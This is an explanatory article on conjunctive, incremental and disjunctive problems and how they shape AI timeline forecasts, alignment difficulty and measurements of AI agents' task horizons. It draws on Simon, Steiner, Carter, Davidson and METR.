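# Conjunctive and incremental problems in AI forecasting and strategy

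## What makes a problem conjunctive or incremental

A problem is conjunctive if solving it requires several things to all go right, and incremental if many small gains add up to progress. A four-digit combination lock is conjunctive because it stays closed whether one digit is wrong or all four are. Making a car lighter is incremental. A thinner seat frame takes off two kilograms and a smaller battery five more, and each saving helps even without the other. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), or who judge how hard it will be to make AI safe, often base their conclusions on a belief about which kind of problem they face.

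### How the parts combine

A problem is *conjunctive* if solving it requires meeting several conditions, and meeting only some of them achieves little or nothing. It is *incremental* if many separate gains add up, each useful without the rest. It is *disjunctive* if any one of several approaches would solve it. For example, a person locked out of a house with three doors needs a key to only one of them.

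These definitions can be written mathematically, with x₁, x₂, … xₙ standing for how well each part has gone, from 0 for failure to 1 for full success. The result is the sum of these values in an incremental problem, the maximum in a disjunctive problem, and either the product or the minimum in a conjunctive problem. If each part can only succeed or fail, the product and the minimum are both 1 when every part succeeds and 0 otherwise. They can differ when parts can partly succeed. If no part is at zero, progress on any part increases the product, but only progress on the *weak link*, the worst-performing part, increases the minimum. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to one of three parts that start at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

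| Rule | Kind of problem | Starting result | After raising a strong part to 1.0 | After raising the weak part to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Conjunctive | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.243 |
| Minimum | Conjunctive | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sum | Incremental | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Maximum | Disjunctive | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Improving any part by 0.1 raises the sum by the same amount. If the parts are multiplied instead, raising a weak part from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the result by half, while raising a strong part from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by a ninth.

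"Conjunctive" and "incremental" describe goals, not objects. Reducing a car's weight is incremental because each part adds to the total, but getting the car to drive is conjunctive because the engine, wheels and steering must all work. Two people who agree about how cars work can therefore disagree about whether "the car problem" is conjunctive if they have different goals in mind.

### Four properties that come apart

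The definition of a conjunctive problem does not imply that the problem has many requirements, that only a great leap will solve it, or that people learn nothing from failed attempts. People often assume these things when they call a problem conjunctive.

Whether a problem is conjunctive or incremental depends on *partial credit*, the value that someone obtains from meeting only some of the requirements, and not on the number of requirements. A lock with two digits is easier to open than a lock with ten, but it is just as conjunctive, because getting some of the digits right gives no partial credit. Making a car lighter is incremental even though the car has hundreds of parts that an engineer might lighten, because each lightened part gives some partial credit.

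Whether a problem is conjunctive or incremental also doesn't depend on the size of single advances. Suppose engineers make a car 200 kilograms lighter, saving 150 by replacing its steel body with an aluminium one and 50 through forty minor changes. The problem is incremental because the savings add up, even though one change produced three quarters of the progress.

The remaining property is feedback, meaning whether a failed attempt gives usable information about what to try next. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives an example in which feedback changes but partial credit does not. A safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations. A thief searching blindly will try about fifty billion billion of them, or half, on average before the door opens. If the safe is defective and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief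 can set each dial separately in about fifty tries, or about five hundred for all ten. Both safes have ten requirements and yield no money for nine correct dials, so the difference in difficulty comes entirely from feedback.

### Simon's watchmakers

Simon's better-known example concerds two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down a half-built watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he must start again. Hora builds his from subassemblies of ten parts that hold together once complete. Ten of these make a larger unit, and ten larger units make the watch, so when Hora answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

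Simon supposed a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption to finish a watch, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004 (Simon gives 44 watches per million attempts). Hora needs to add only ten parts in a row to finish an assembly, so his attempts succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (a hundred small units, ten larger ones and the final one), but this extra work is small compared with the work Tempus loses to interruptions.

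Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as much working time per watch as Hora. That ratio is too high by a factor of about two, because his shortcut counts roughly five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them run to the full ten. Counting every part added gives about 2.3 million additions per watch for Tempus and about 1,200 for Hora, a ratio near two thousand. The correction doesn't affect the argument. Simon meant the parable as a model of how complex organisms could evolve in the time available, and even for that purpose he warned against taking the numerical estimate seriously. He did take seriously the idea that the time required depends on how many stable intermediate forms exist and how they are spaced.

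Stable intermediate forms turn a conjunctive task into an incremental one. They make the watchmaker's labour incremental, but the sale remains conjunctive, because a customer will pay nothing for an unfinished watch with 990 parts, whether Hora or Tempus built it. Hora still gets partial credit for that watch, since he will not have to repeat the work, while Tempus gets none. The two watches are equally complex, so this difference comes entirely from their design, and a task's subject does not always determine whether it is conjunctive or incremental.

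Simon extended the point to problem-solving in general. Someone looking for a proof of a difficult theorem tries many paths and abandons most of them. A partial result that she can recognise as progress plays the same role as one of Hora's finished subassemblies, as do the clicks that the thief gets from the defective safe.

### Related terms

"Conjunctive problem" and "incremental problem" are not an established pair of technical terms, but writers on AI use "conjunctive" informally, usually as a criticism. For instance, a commenter called the forecast *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it made the outcome depend on more separate conditions than it had to.

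The closest formal equivalent of this distinction comes from social psychology. In *Group Processes and Productivity* (1972), Ivan Steiner classified group tasks partly by how members' contributions combine. In an additive task, such as shovelling snow or pulling a rope, the contributions add up. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a mathematics problem, the group chooses one member's answer and can do as well as its best member if it recognises who that is. In a conjunctive task, such as a roped climb, everyone must finish and the slowest member sets the pace. Steiner also described compensatory tasks, in which the group averages its members' judgments, and discretionary tasks, in which it chooses how to combine contributions. The type of task determines what a larger group can achieve. Four people might pull four times the weight that one can, but they would not be expected to climb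 a mountain four times as fast, and each added climber increases the chance that the group includes a slow one.

People also misjudge which type of task they have. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, lists confusion about the combination rule as a typical problem in groups, and gives the example of treating additive tasks as if they were conjunctive.

In a study of AI forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew a second related distinction, between predictions that AI will result from "grind", meaning hard work and money, and predictions that it will take "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. They thought people were fairly good at predicting grind. Their extreme example was Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of many engineers average out to a regular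 trend. They thought insight was much harder to predict, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to say when such a problem will be solved. AI might be even harder to predict, they added, because the Riemann hypothesis is at least clearly stated, whereas nobody knows which insights AI would require. Prediction would be easier in the disjunctive case, where any one of several insights could lead to AI on its own, but they thought people needed good grounds for assuming this.

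Their example, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026 by Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, as Euronews reported in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before it arrived. Mowshowitz thought forecasters there really expected it somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026, because many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date. This is only one case, but it fits the claim that forecasts of insight need wide error bars, and here the forecasts were too late. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge and Claude started from two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and carried them over to the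 real one. A proof is conjunctive, since one gap ruins it, but they could still build this one from pieces that worked.

The distinction between grind and insight does not exactly match the one between incremental and conjunctive problems. Armstrong and Sotala counted making a video game as grind, or predictable work, with release dates that are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. But a game cannot be sold until its art, programming and play-testing are all in place, so it is also conjunctive. Armstrong and Sotala were chiefly describing the size and predictability of single advances. Their idea of insight is close to what forecasters call a *breakthrough*, an advance that steady work on known methods cannot be counted on to deliver by a given date.

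The same study's finding that AI experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions has not held up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. The analysis had treated the column as a record of who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. The distinction between grind and insight does not depend on that column.

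### Why the structure matters for AGI and alignment

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Definitions vary between forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala, for example, meant a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a level like this.

A forecaster who takes AGI to be incremental can extend a trend and estimate when it will cross the AGI threshold. If AGI is conjunctive, it arrives only when the last requirement is met, and faster progress on the others does not bring that date forward. If any of several routes would suffice, AGI arrives when the first one succeeds. The width of the error bars also depends on the *lumpiness* of progress, the extent to which it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many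 forecasters skipped this analysis. Forecasters who predicted AI for the year in which computers would match some measure of the brain were treating it as grind, or work that requires no new insights, often without arguing for that assumption.

Reasoning from a list of requirements can also lead to early forecasts for AGI. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes a "no blockers" intuition that researchers have now removed the known obstacles to AGI, so it could come at any time. The essay casts doubt on this intuition and suggests that ideas known to be sufficient for building AGI are neither widespread nor obvious. Removing every obstacle on a list shows that none remain only if the list was complete.

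*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If alignment is incremental, a training method that removes a fifth of a system's misbehaviour is useful by itself, and later methods can remove more. If it is conjunctive, a developer who has solved four problems out of five may be barely safer than one who has solved none, and another year of work on those four would be mostly wasted.

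Feedback matters as much as partial credit. Developers can learn from an AI system's failures as long as they can correct them, but some writers expect a *first critical try*, when a failure of alignment could not be corrected. Similarly, the clicks in Simon's safe make it easy to open for a thief who has time to try five hundred settings, but they don't help a thief who can try only one.

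## How joint requirements change the odds and the waiting time

If a project needs A, B and C to succeed, the probability that all three do is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is the *chain rule*. P(B given A) is a *conditional probability*, the probability of B given that A happens. The last term is the probability of C given that both A and B happen. A doesn't have to come first in time, and the rule gives the same answer whichever requirement a forecaster starts with.

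Requirements are *independent* if success on some of them doesn't change the chance of success on the others. The conditional probabilities then equal the ordinary ones, so three requirements at 50% each have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The joint probability can be low even when each requirement is likely to be met, if there are enough of them. Seven independent requirements at 90% each have only a 48% chance of all being met.

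### Requirements that succeed or fail together

Suppose instead that the three requirements share a common cause, such as funding. Funding is equally likely to be generous, which gives each requirement a 90% chance of being met, or poor, which gives each a 10% chance. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall. But all three are met 72.9% of the time with generous funding (0.9³) and 0.1% of the time with poor funding (0.1³), so the overall chance of meeting all three is 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% for independent requirements.

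The chain rule gives the same answer. If A succeeds, funding is probably generous, so the chance of B rises from 50% to 82%. If A and B both succeed, the chance of C rises to 89%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5%.

A forecaster who multiplied three 50% chances together would be using unconditional probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones. The error grows with the number of requirements. For ten requirements with the same common cause, the right answer is 17%, while multiplying ten 50% chances gives 0.1%. This mistake is one part of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages.

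Multiplying unconditional probabilities can also give too high an estimate of the joint probability. If the requirements compete for the same engineers, success on A makes success on B less likely. If there is only enough money to finish two of the three, the joint probability is zero. A forecaster who knows only that each requirement has a 50% chance can conclude only that the joint probability is somewhere from zero to 50%.

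### Waiting for several breakthroughs

A probability of success needs a date, and the date depends on whether people can work on the requirements at the same time. For example, three breakthroughs might each have an *exponential* waiting time that averages ten years. The chance that one that hasn't arrived yet will arrive in the next year is then the same however long people have already waited. The chance that a given breakthrough has arrived after t years is 1 − e^(−t/10), or 63% after ten years. This is more than half because a few very long waits pull the average up.

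If researchers pursue the three breakthroughs in parallel, and the breakthroughs are independent, the chance of having all three within ten years is 0.63³, or 25%. The average wait for all three is 18.3 years, which is the sum of three stages. The first breakthrough takes a third of ten years on average, or 3.3 years, because any of the three can end the wait. The second takes another five years, half of ten, because two remain. The last takes another ten years, more than half the total, because the time already spent has not brought it any closer.

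If each breakthrough has to wait for the one before it, the average wait for all three is 10 + 10 + 10, or 30 years. The chance of finishing within ten years is the chance that at least three breakthroughs arrive in a decade, given an average rate of one per decade. The number that arrive follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counts of random events. It gives a 36.8% chance of no breakthroughs, 36.8% of exactly one and 18.4% of exactly two, which leaves 8% for three or more.

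| What the project needs | Average wait | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three breakthroughs | 3.3 years | 95% |
| One particular breakthrough | 10 years | 63% |
| All three, pursued in parallel | 18.3 years | 25% |
| All three, pursued in sequence | 30 years | 8% |

The difference between parallel and sequential work grows with the number of breakthroughs required. The average wait for n parallel breakthroughs is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) years, which is 29 years for ten breakthroughs and 52 years for a hundred. In sequence, the average waits would be 100 and 1,000 years.

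The arrangement also affects how much speeding up one breakthrough shortens the total wait. If one of the three breakthroughs takes 50 years on average and the other two still take ten, the average wait is 53 years in parallel and 70 in sequence. Halving the average time for one of the faster breakthroughs saves five years in sequence, but only about one year in parallel, because the slow breakthrough usually arrives last anyway.

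A common cause changes these results too. Suppose all three breakthroughs take five years on average or all three take fifteen, with equal probability. The average wait for all three, pursued in parallel, is still 18.3 years, but the chance of finishing within ten years rises from 25% to 38%. Finishing early requires all three breakthroughs to come early, and a common cause makes them more likely to do so together.

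Exponential waiting times are convenient, but they leave out accumulated progress. Under this assumption, researchers who have worked on a breakthrough for ten years are no nearer to it than when they began. If work accumulates, waiting times vary less, so needing several breakthroughs in parallel adds less delay. In the extreme case where each breakthrough takes exactly ten years, three in parallel also take ten years, while three in sequence still take thirty.

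### Hard steps

When each breakthrough takes much longer on average than the time available, t, the chance of completing n of them in parallel grows roughly in proportion to tⁿ. For example, a breakthrough with an average wait of 1,000 years has about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, so three of them in parallel have about a one in a million chance. Within twenty years, each has about a 2% chance, and all three have about eight chances in a million. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the joint probability by about 2³.

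If the steps must happen in a fixed order, the probability is lower but grows in the same way. Three steps can happen in six orders and only one counts, so the probability is about a sixth of what it would be if they could happen in any order.

This result comes from an argument about evolution in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, by the physicist Brandon Carter (1983). Carter noted that life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and that the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion in all. These numbers differ only by a factor of about two, though nothing obvious connects them. If intelligent life typically evolved in much less time than the Sun's lifetime, it should have appeared when the Sun was young. Carter thought it would be an unlikely coincidence for the typical time to match the Sun's lifetime, so he concluded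 that the typical time is far longer. On most planets like Earth, the star would then burn out before intelligent life appeared. Observers would find themselves only on the rare planets where it appeared in time, and usually fairly late in the star's life.

Carter modelled evolution as a series of essential steps and ignored the easy ones, which would almost certainly happen in time. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows roughly as tⁿ, so if they all fit into a limited period, the last one tends to come late, with about 1/(n + 1) of the period left on average. One hard step would leave half of the Sun's life remaining, and ten would leave an eleventh. Since about half remains, Carter inferred that there had been only one or two hard steps.

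That number depended on how long Earth will stay habitable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that more recent models give complex life only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, so 70–80% of the habitable period has already passed. By Carter's reasoning, this fits two to four hard steps. Every later proposal they surveyed had more than two.

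When hard steps all happen in time, they also tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. In these successful cases, a step that would normally take a trillion years has to fit into the same few billion years as the rest. Mills and colleagues checked the spacing of five commonly proposed hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. The gaps averaged 0.84 billion years, and the longest were only two or three times the shortest.

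They nevertheless doubt that any of these steps was hard. In their alternative, Earth's environment was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals or humans, and each appeared once conditions allowed it. They question whether evolution was the kind of process the tⁿ rule describes, not the rule itself, and they don't claim to have refuted Carter. The same doubt applies to other histories of success when people can examine only the cases that succeeded, because the time each step took is then poor evidence of how hard it was.

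### Davidson's conjunctive model of AGI

Carter's formula gives each step a fixed rate. A forecaster of AGI doesn't know the rates and has to learn about them from the fact that nobody has succeeded yet. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked out how to do this, first treating AGI as a single goal and then as a set of requirements. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

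Davidson asks what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since the field of AI began in 1956, and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate after each year without AGI. Davidson's central choice was 1/300, based on how often ambitious research fields had reached their goals and how often transformative technologies had appeared.

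A second input, the number of *virtual successes*, controls how fast the estimate falls with each failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred failures. With one virtual success the estimate drops to 1/200, but with ten it drops only to 1/110. Davidson mostly used one virtual success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(300 + n), and the chance of AGI within the first N years is N/(299 + N), or 25% for the first hundred years. Given that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

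This version has an odd feature, which is that AGI is more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year. Davidson thought AGI had a better chance in 1970 than in 1957, and the conjunctive version gives that result. It has four steps:

1. Divide AGI into several requirements. These could be separate abilities, such as vision, language and planning, or separate breakthroughs. The forecaster doesn't need to know what they are.
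2. Treat each requirement as a small version of the original problem, with its own unknown chance of success per year. All of them have the same inputs, and they are independent.
3. Multiply the chances for the individual requirements to find the chance that all of them are complete by a given year.
4. Update on the fact that AGI did not exist in 2020. This means only that at least one requirement was still incomplete.

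In symbols, if F(year) is the chance from step 3, the updated forecast for 2036 is (F(2036) − F(2020)) / (1 − F(2020)).

Davidson also adjusted the first-trial probability so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stayed at 25% however many requirements there were. This makes each requirement easier to meet when there are more of them. The first-trial probability for each requirement is 1/300 if there is only one, about 1/100 if there are two and about 1/17 if there are ten.

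### Why more requirements can raise a later forecast

Surprisingly, Davidson's forecast for 2036 rises with the number of requirements, from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The table compares these published forecasts with the probabilities someone in 1956 would have given for each date, calculated from the formulas above.

| Requirements | AGI by 2020, as seen from 1956 | AGI by 2036, as seen from 1956 | AGI by 2056, as seen from 1956 | Davidson's forecast for 2036, given no AGI by 2020 |
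|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 21.1% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 19.8% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 25% | 6.9% |

Every row reaches 25% in 2056 because Davidson held the hundred-year total fixed. Extra requirements make early success less likely, so more of that 25% has to fall in the later years. Between 2020 and 2036, the probability rises by 3.5 percentage points with one requirement and by 6.2 with a hundred.

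The increase therefore depends on holding the total fixed. If a forecaster kept the first-trial probability at 1/300 for each of two requirements, the chance of AGI in the first hundred years would fall from 25% to 6%, and the forecast for 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 1.4%. Davidson didn't do this because he thought 1/300 already allowed for AGI's many requirements. Most of the technologies in the historical comparison had probably needed several achievements too, and he had chosen a low number partly because he thought AGI needed especially many. A forecaster who had not considered this when choosing the number should lower it first.

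The choice of a hundred years also matters. Davidson found that fixing the 500-year total instead could lower the forecast for 2036, if that total was low enough. Fixing such a low total amounts to believing that AGI has so many independent requirements that a century of work has almost no chance of meeting them all. He thought this view deserved some weight but not confidence.

Davidson also simulated a sequential version, in which researchers complete the steps in order, at most one per year. This shifts the forecast in the same direction but by more, so the chance of success stays low for longer and then rises further. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI takes about fifty years to overtake the chance in the single-goal version. After that, the two differ by no more than a factor of about two.

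The 2021 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's overall estimate, which also counted trials by research effort and computing power, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems could do. Epoch AI considered this a weakness in 2022, and the omission matters more as AI advances. The formulas still work for any list of independent requirements.

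### What changes if several requirements remain

In the conjunctive model, the forecaster knows only that at least one requirement is still missing. With a hundred requirements, the model implies that two or three were probably missing in 2020, with a 29% chance that only one was. The case with one missing requirement accounts for about four fifths of the 6.9% forecast, because one requirement is far more likely to be met by 2036 than several are.

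A forecaster who knows that several requirements remain has to discard that case, which sharply lowers the forecast. Davidson illustrated this with requirements that researchers had failed to meet in 64 years of trying, giving each a very optimistic first-trial probability of one half.

| Requirements still unmet in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting all by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
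| Chance of meeting all by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Three missing requirements are enough to bring the forecast for 2036 below 1%, although the chance over the following century remains substantial. Forecasts that list the steps still missing before AGI often produce low probabilities this way.

The table relies heavily on the assumption that the requirements are independent, so that success on one carries no information about the others. Davidson points out that the table would be the same if AGI had started with a thousand requirements and researchers had already met 997 of them. Most people would take those 997 successes as a sign that the last three were achievable, but the independence assumption rules out that inference. In terms of the chain rule, it replaces the chance of the 998th success given the previous 997 with the unconditional chance of that success.

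The 64 years of failure matter just as much. Researchers discover some requirements only after meeting earlier ones. If they had been working on the last three for only five years by 2020, the same rule would give each a 73% chance of being met by 2036, and all three together a 38% chance instead of 0.8%.

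## Why steady gains in the parts can bring sudden success or none

A task can be conjunctive even if the person or system doing it improves incrementally. Suppose an AI system has to complete 20 steps in a row, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task only 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

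| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. When p is close to 1, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a task about ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success.

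The apparent speed of progress therefore depends on the length of the task. When reliability on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of completing 20 steps rises by 16 percentage points, and the chance of completing 500 steps rises from under 1% to 61%. Someone who tested only the 500-step task would see a long run of failures and then sudden success, even though reliability on each step had improved steadily.

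### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger language models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper concluded that simply extrapolating from the performance of smaller models could not predict such abilities.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A model that adds two four-digit numbers usually gets credit only if every digit is right, so its score behaves like pⁿ. When they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by the number of changes needed to correct them, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities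 occurred under two scoring rules, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for ranking the right multiple-choice option first. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

This explanation doesn't make the jumps any less real. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right test of whether a model can supply phone numbers. A score that gives partial credit is still useful as a warning, because it shows improvement before the first success. To predict from it when success will come, a forecaster also needs to know how many steps the task has and whether mistakes are independent.

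Some thresholds come from the model itself rather than from how it is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that smoother scores remove some jumps, but not all.

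### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same arithmetic to argue that language models had no future. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", LeCun assumed that each token has some probability e of being an unrecoverable mistake. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. A model that made one such mistake every thousand tokens on average would get a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts.

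The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how small e is and whether it stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out that, by the same formula, once a model is reliable, a small further gain in reliability per step greatly lengthens the tasks it can do. They then tested whether the error rate does stay constant.

Their test needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best performer, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

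The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models they tried. Mistakes therefore made further mistakes more likely, which is worse than LeCun assumed. But Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

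Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in one turn at least 80% of the time. Models that answered without first reasoning completed no more than six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If a single mistake makes the whole task fail, and mistakes are equally likely at each step, the last three results correspond to accuracies of about 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99% per step. The model that can do 2,176 steps is then less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per step than the one that can do 120. However, the task is artificial, and a model could in principle add many of the numbers in parallel, so success on it doesn't guarantee success on long practical tasks.

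### Failure rates on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) on more realistic work, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and agents often finish them several times faster than people.

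Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work that a human would need. Each agent's success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to the predicted third, given how noisy the data were. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

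Later agents fit this pattern less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and an 80% horizon of 66 minutes, less than a fifth as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lists a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, about a tenth as long.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that every model's failure rate declined as a task went on. On Hamilton's typical estimate for AI agents, an agent should succeed at 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate, but it should do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the longest task it completes 99% of the time is less than 40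 seconds on Hamilton's estimate, compared with about ten minutes under a constant rate. Ord warned that nobody knows these 99% horizons well, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons twenty times as long.

The declining failure rate may come from averaging across tasks. An agent could have a constant failure rate within every task, low for some tasks and high for others. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, while its success on the easy ones falls slowly, so its average success rate levels off. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

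Running an agent several times on the same task can help show whether it fails because of a string of small risks or because it cannot do the task. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all six attempts at only one task in 64, and fail on all six equally rarely. METR runs each task about six times, and found that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Many of GPT-5's failures were therefore on tasks it could not do at all, and had little to do with a string of small risks.

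Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, Zhao gave each model the same task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps, and compared its accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version in all four experiments, so p in pⁿ can change with n. The longer lists in the instructions seemed to be the biggest cause in both models, but they explained only about half of the drop in the second. When the lists stayed the same, asking for more steps made little difference to the first model's accuracy but still lowered the second's.

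The horizons have kept growing. METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in Ord's 2025 data.

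The estimated doubling time is less uncertain than the time horizons themselves. Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. METR has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

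The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how many steps it has. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

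### Where error correction breaks the formula

The formula pⁿ assumes that any mistake ends the attempt. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 1% of steps end the attempt. Its chance of completing a task then falls to 50% at about 69 steps, rather than at about 7. Agents can therefore take on longer tasks by repairing more of their mistakes, even if they make just as many.

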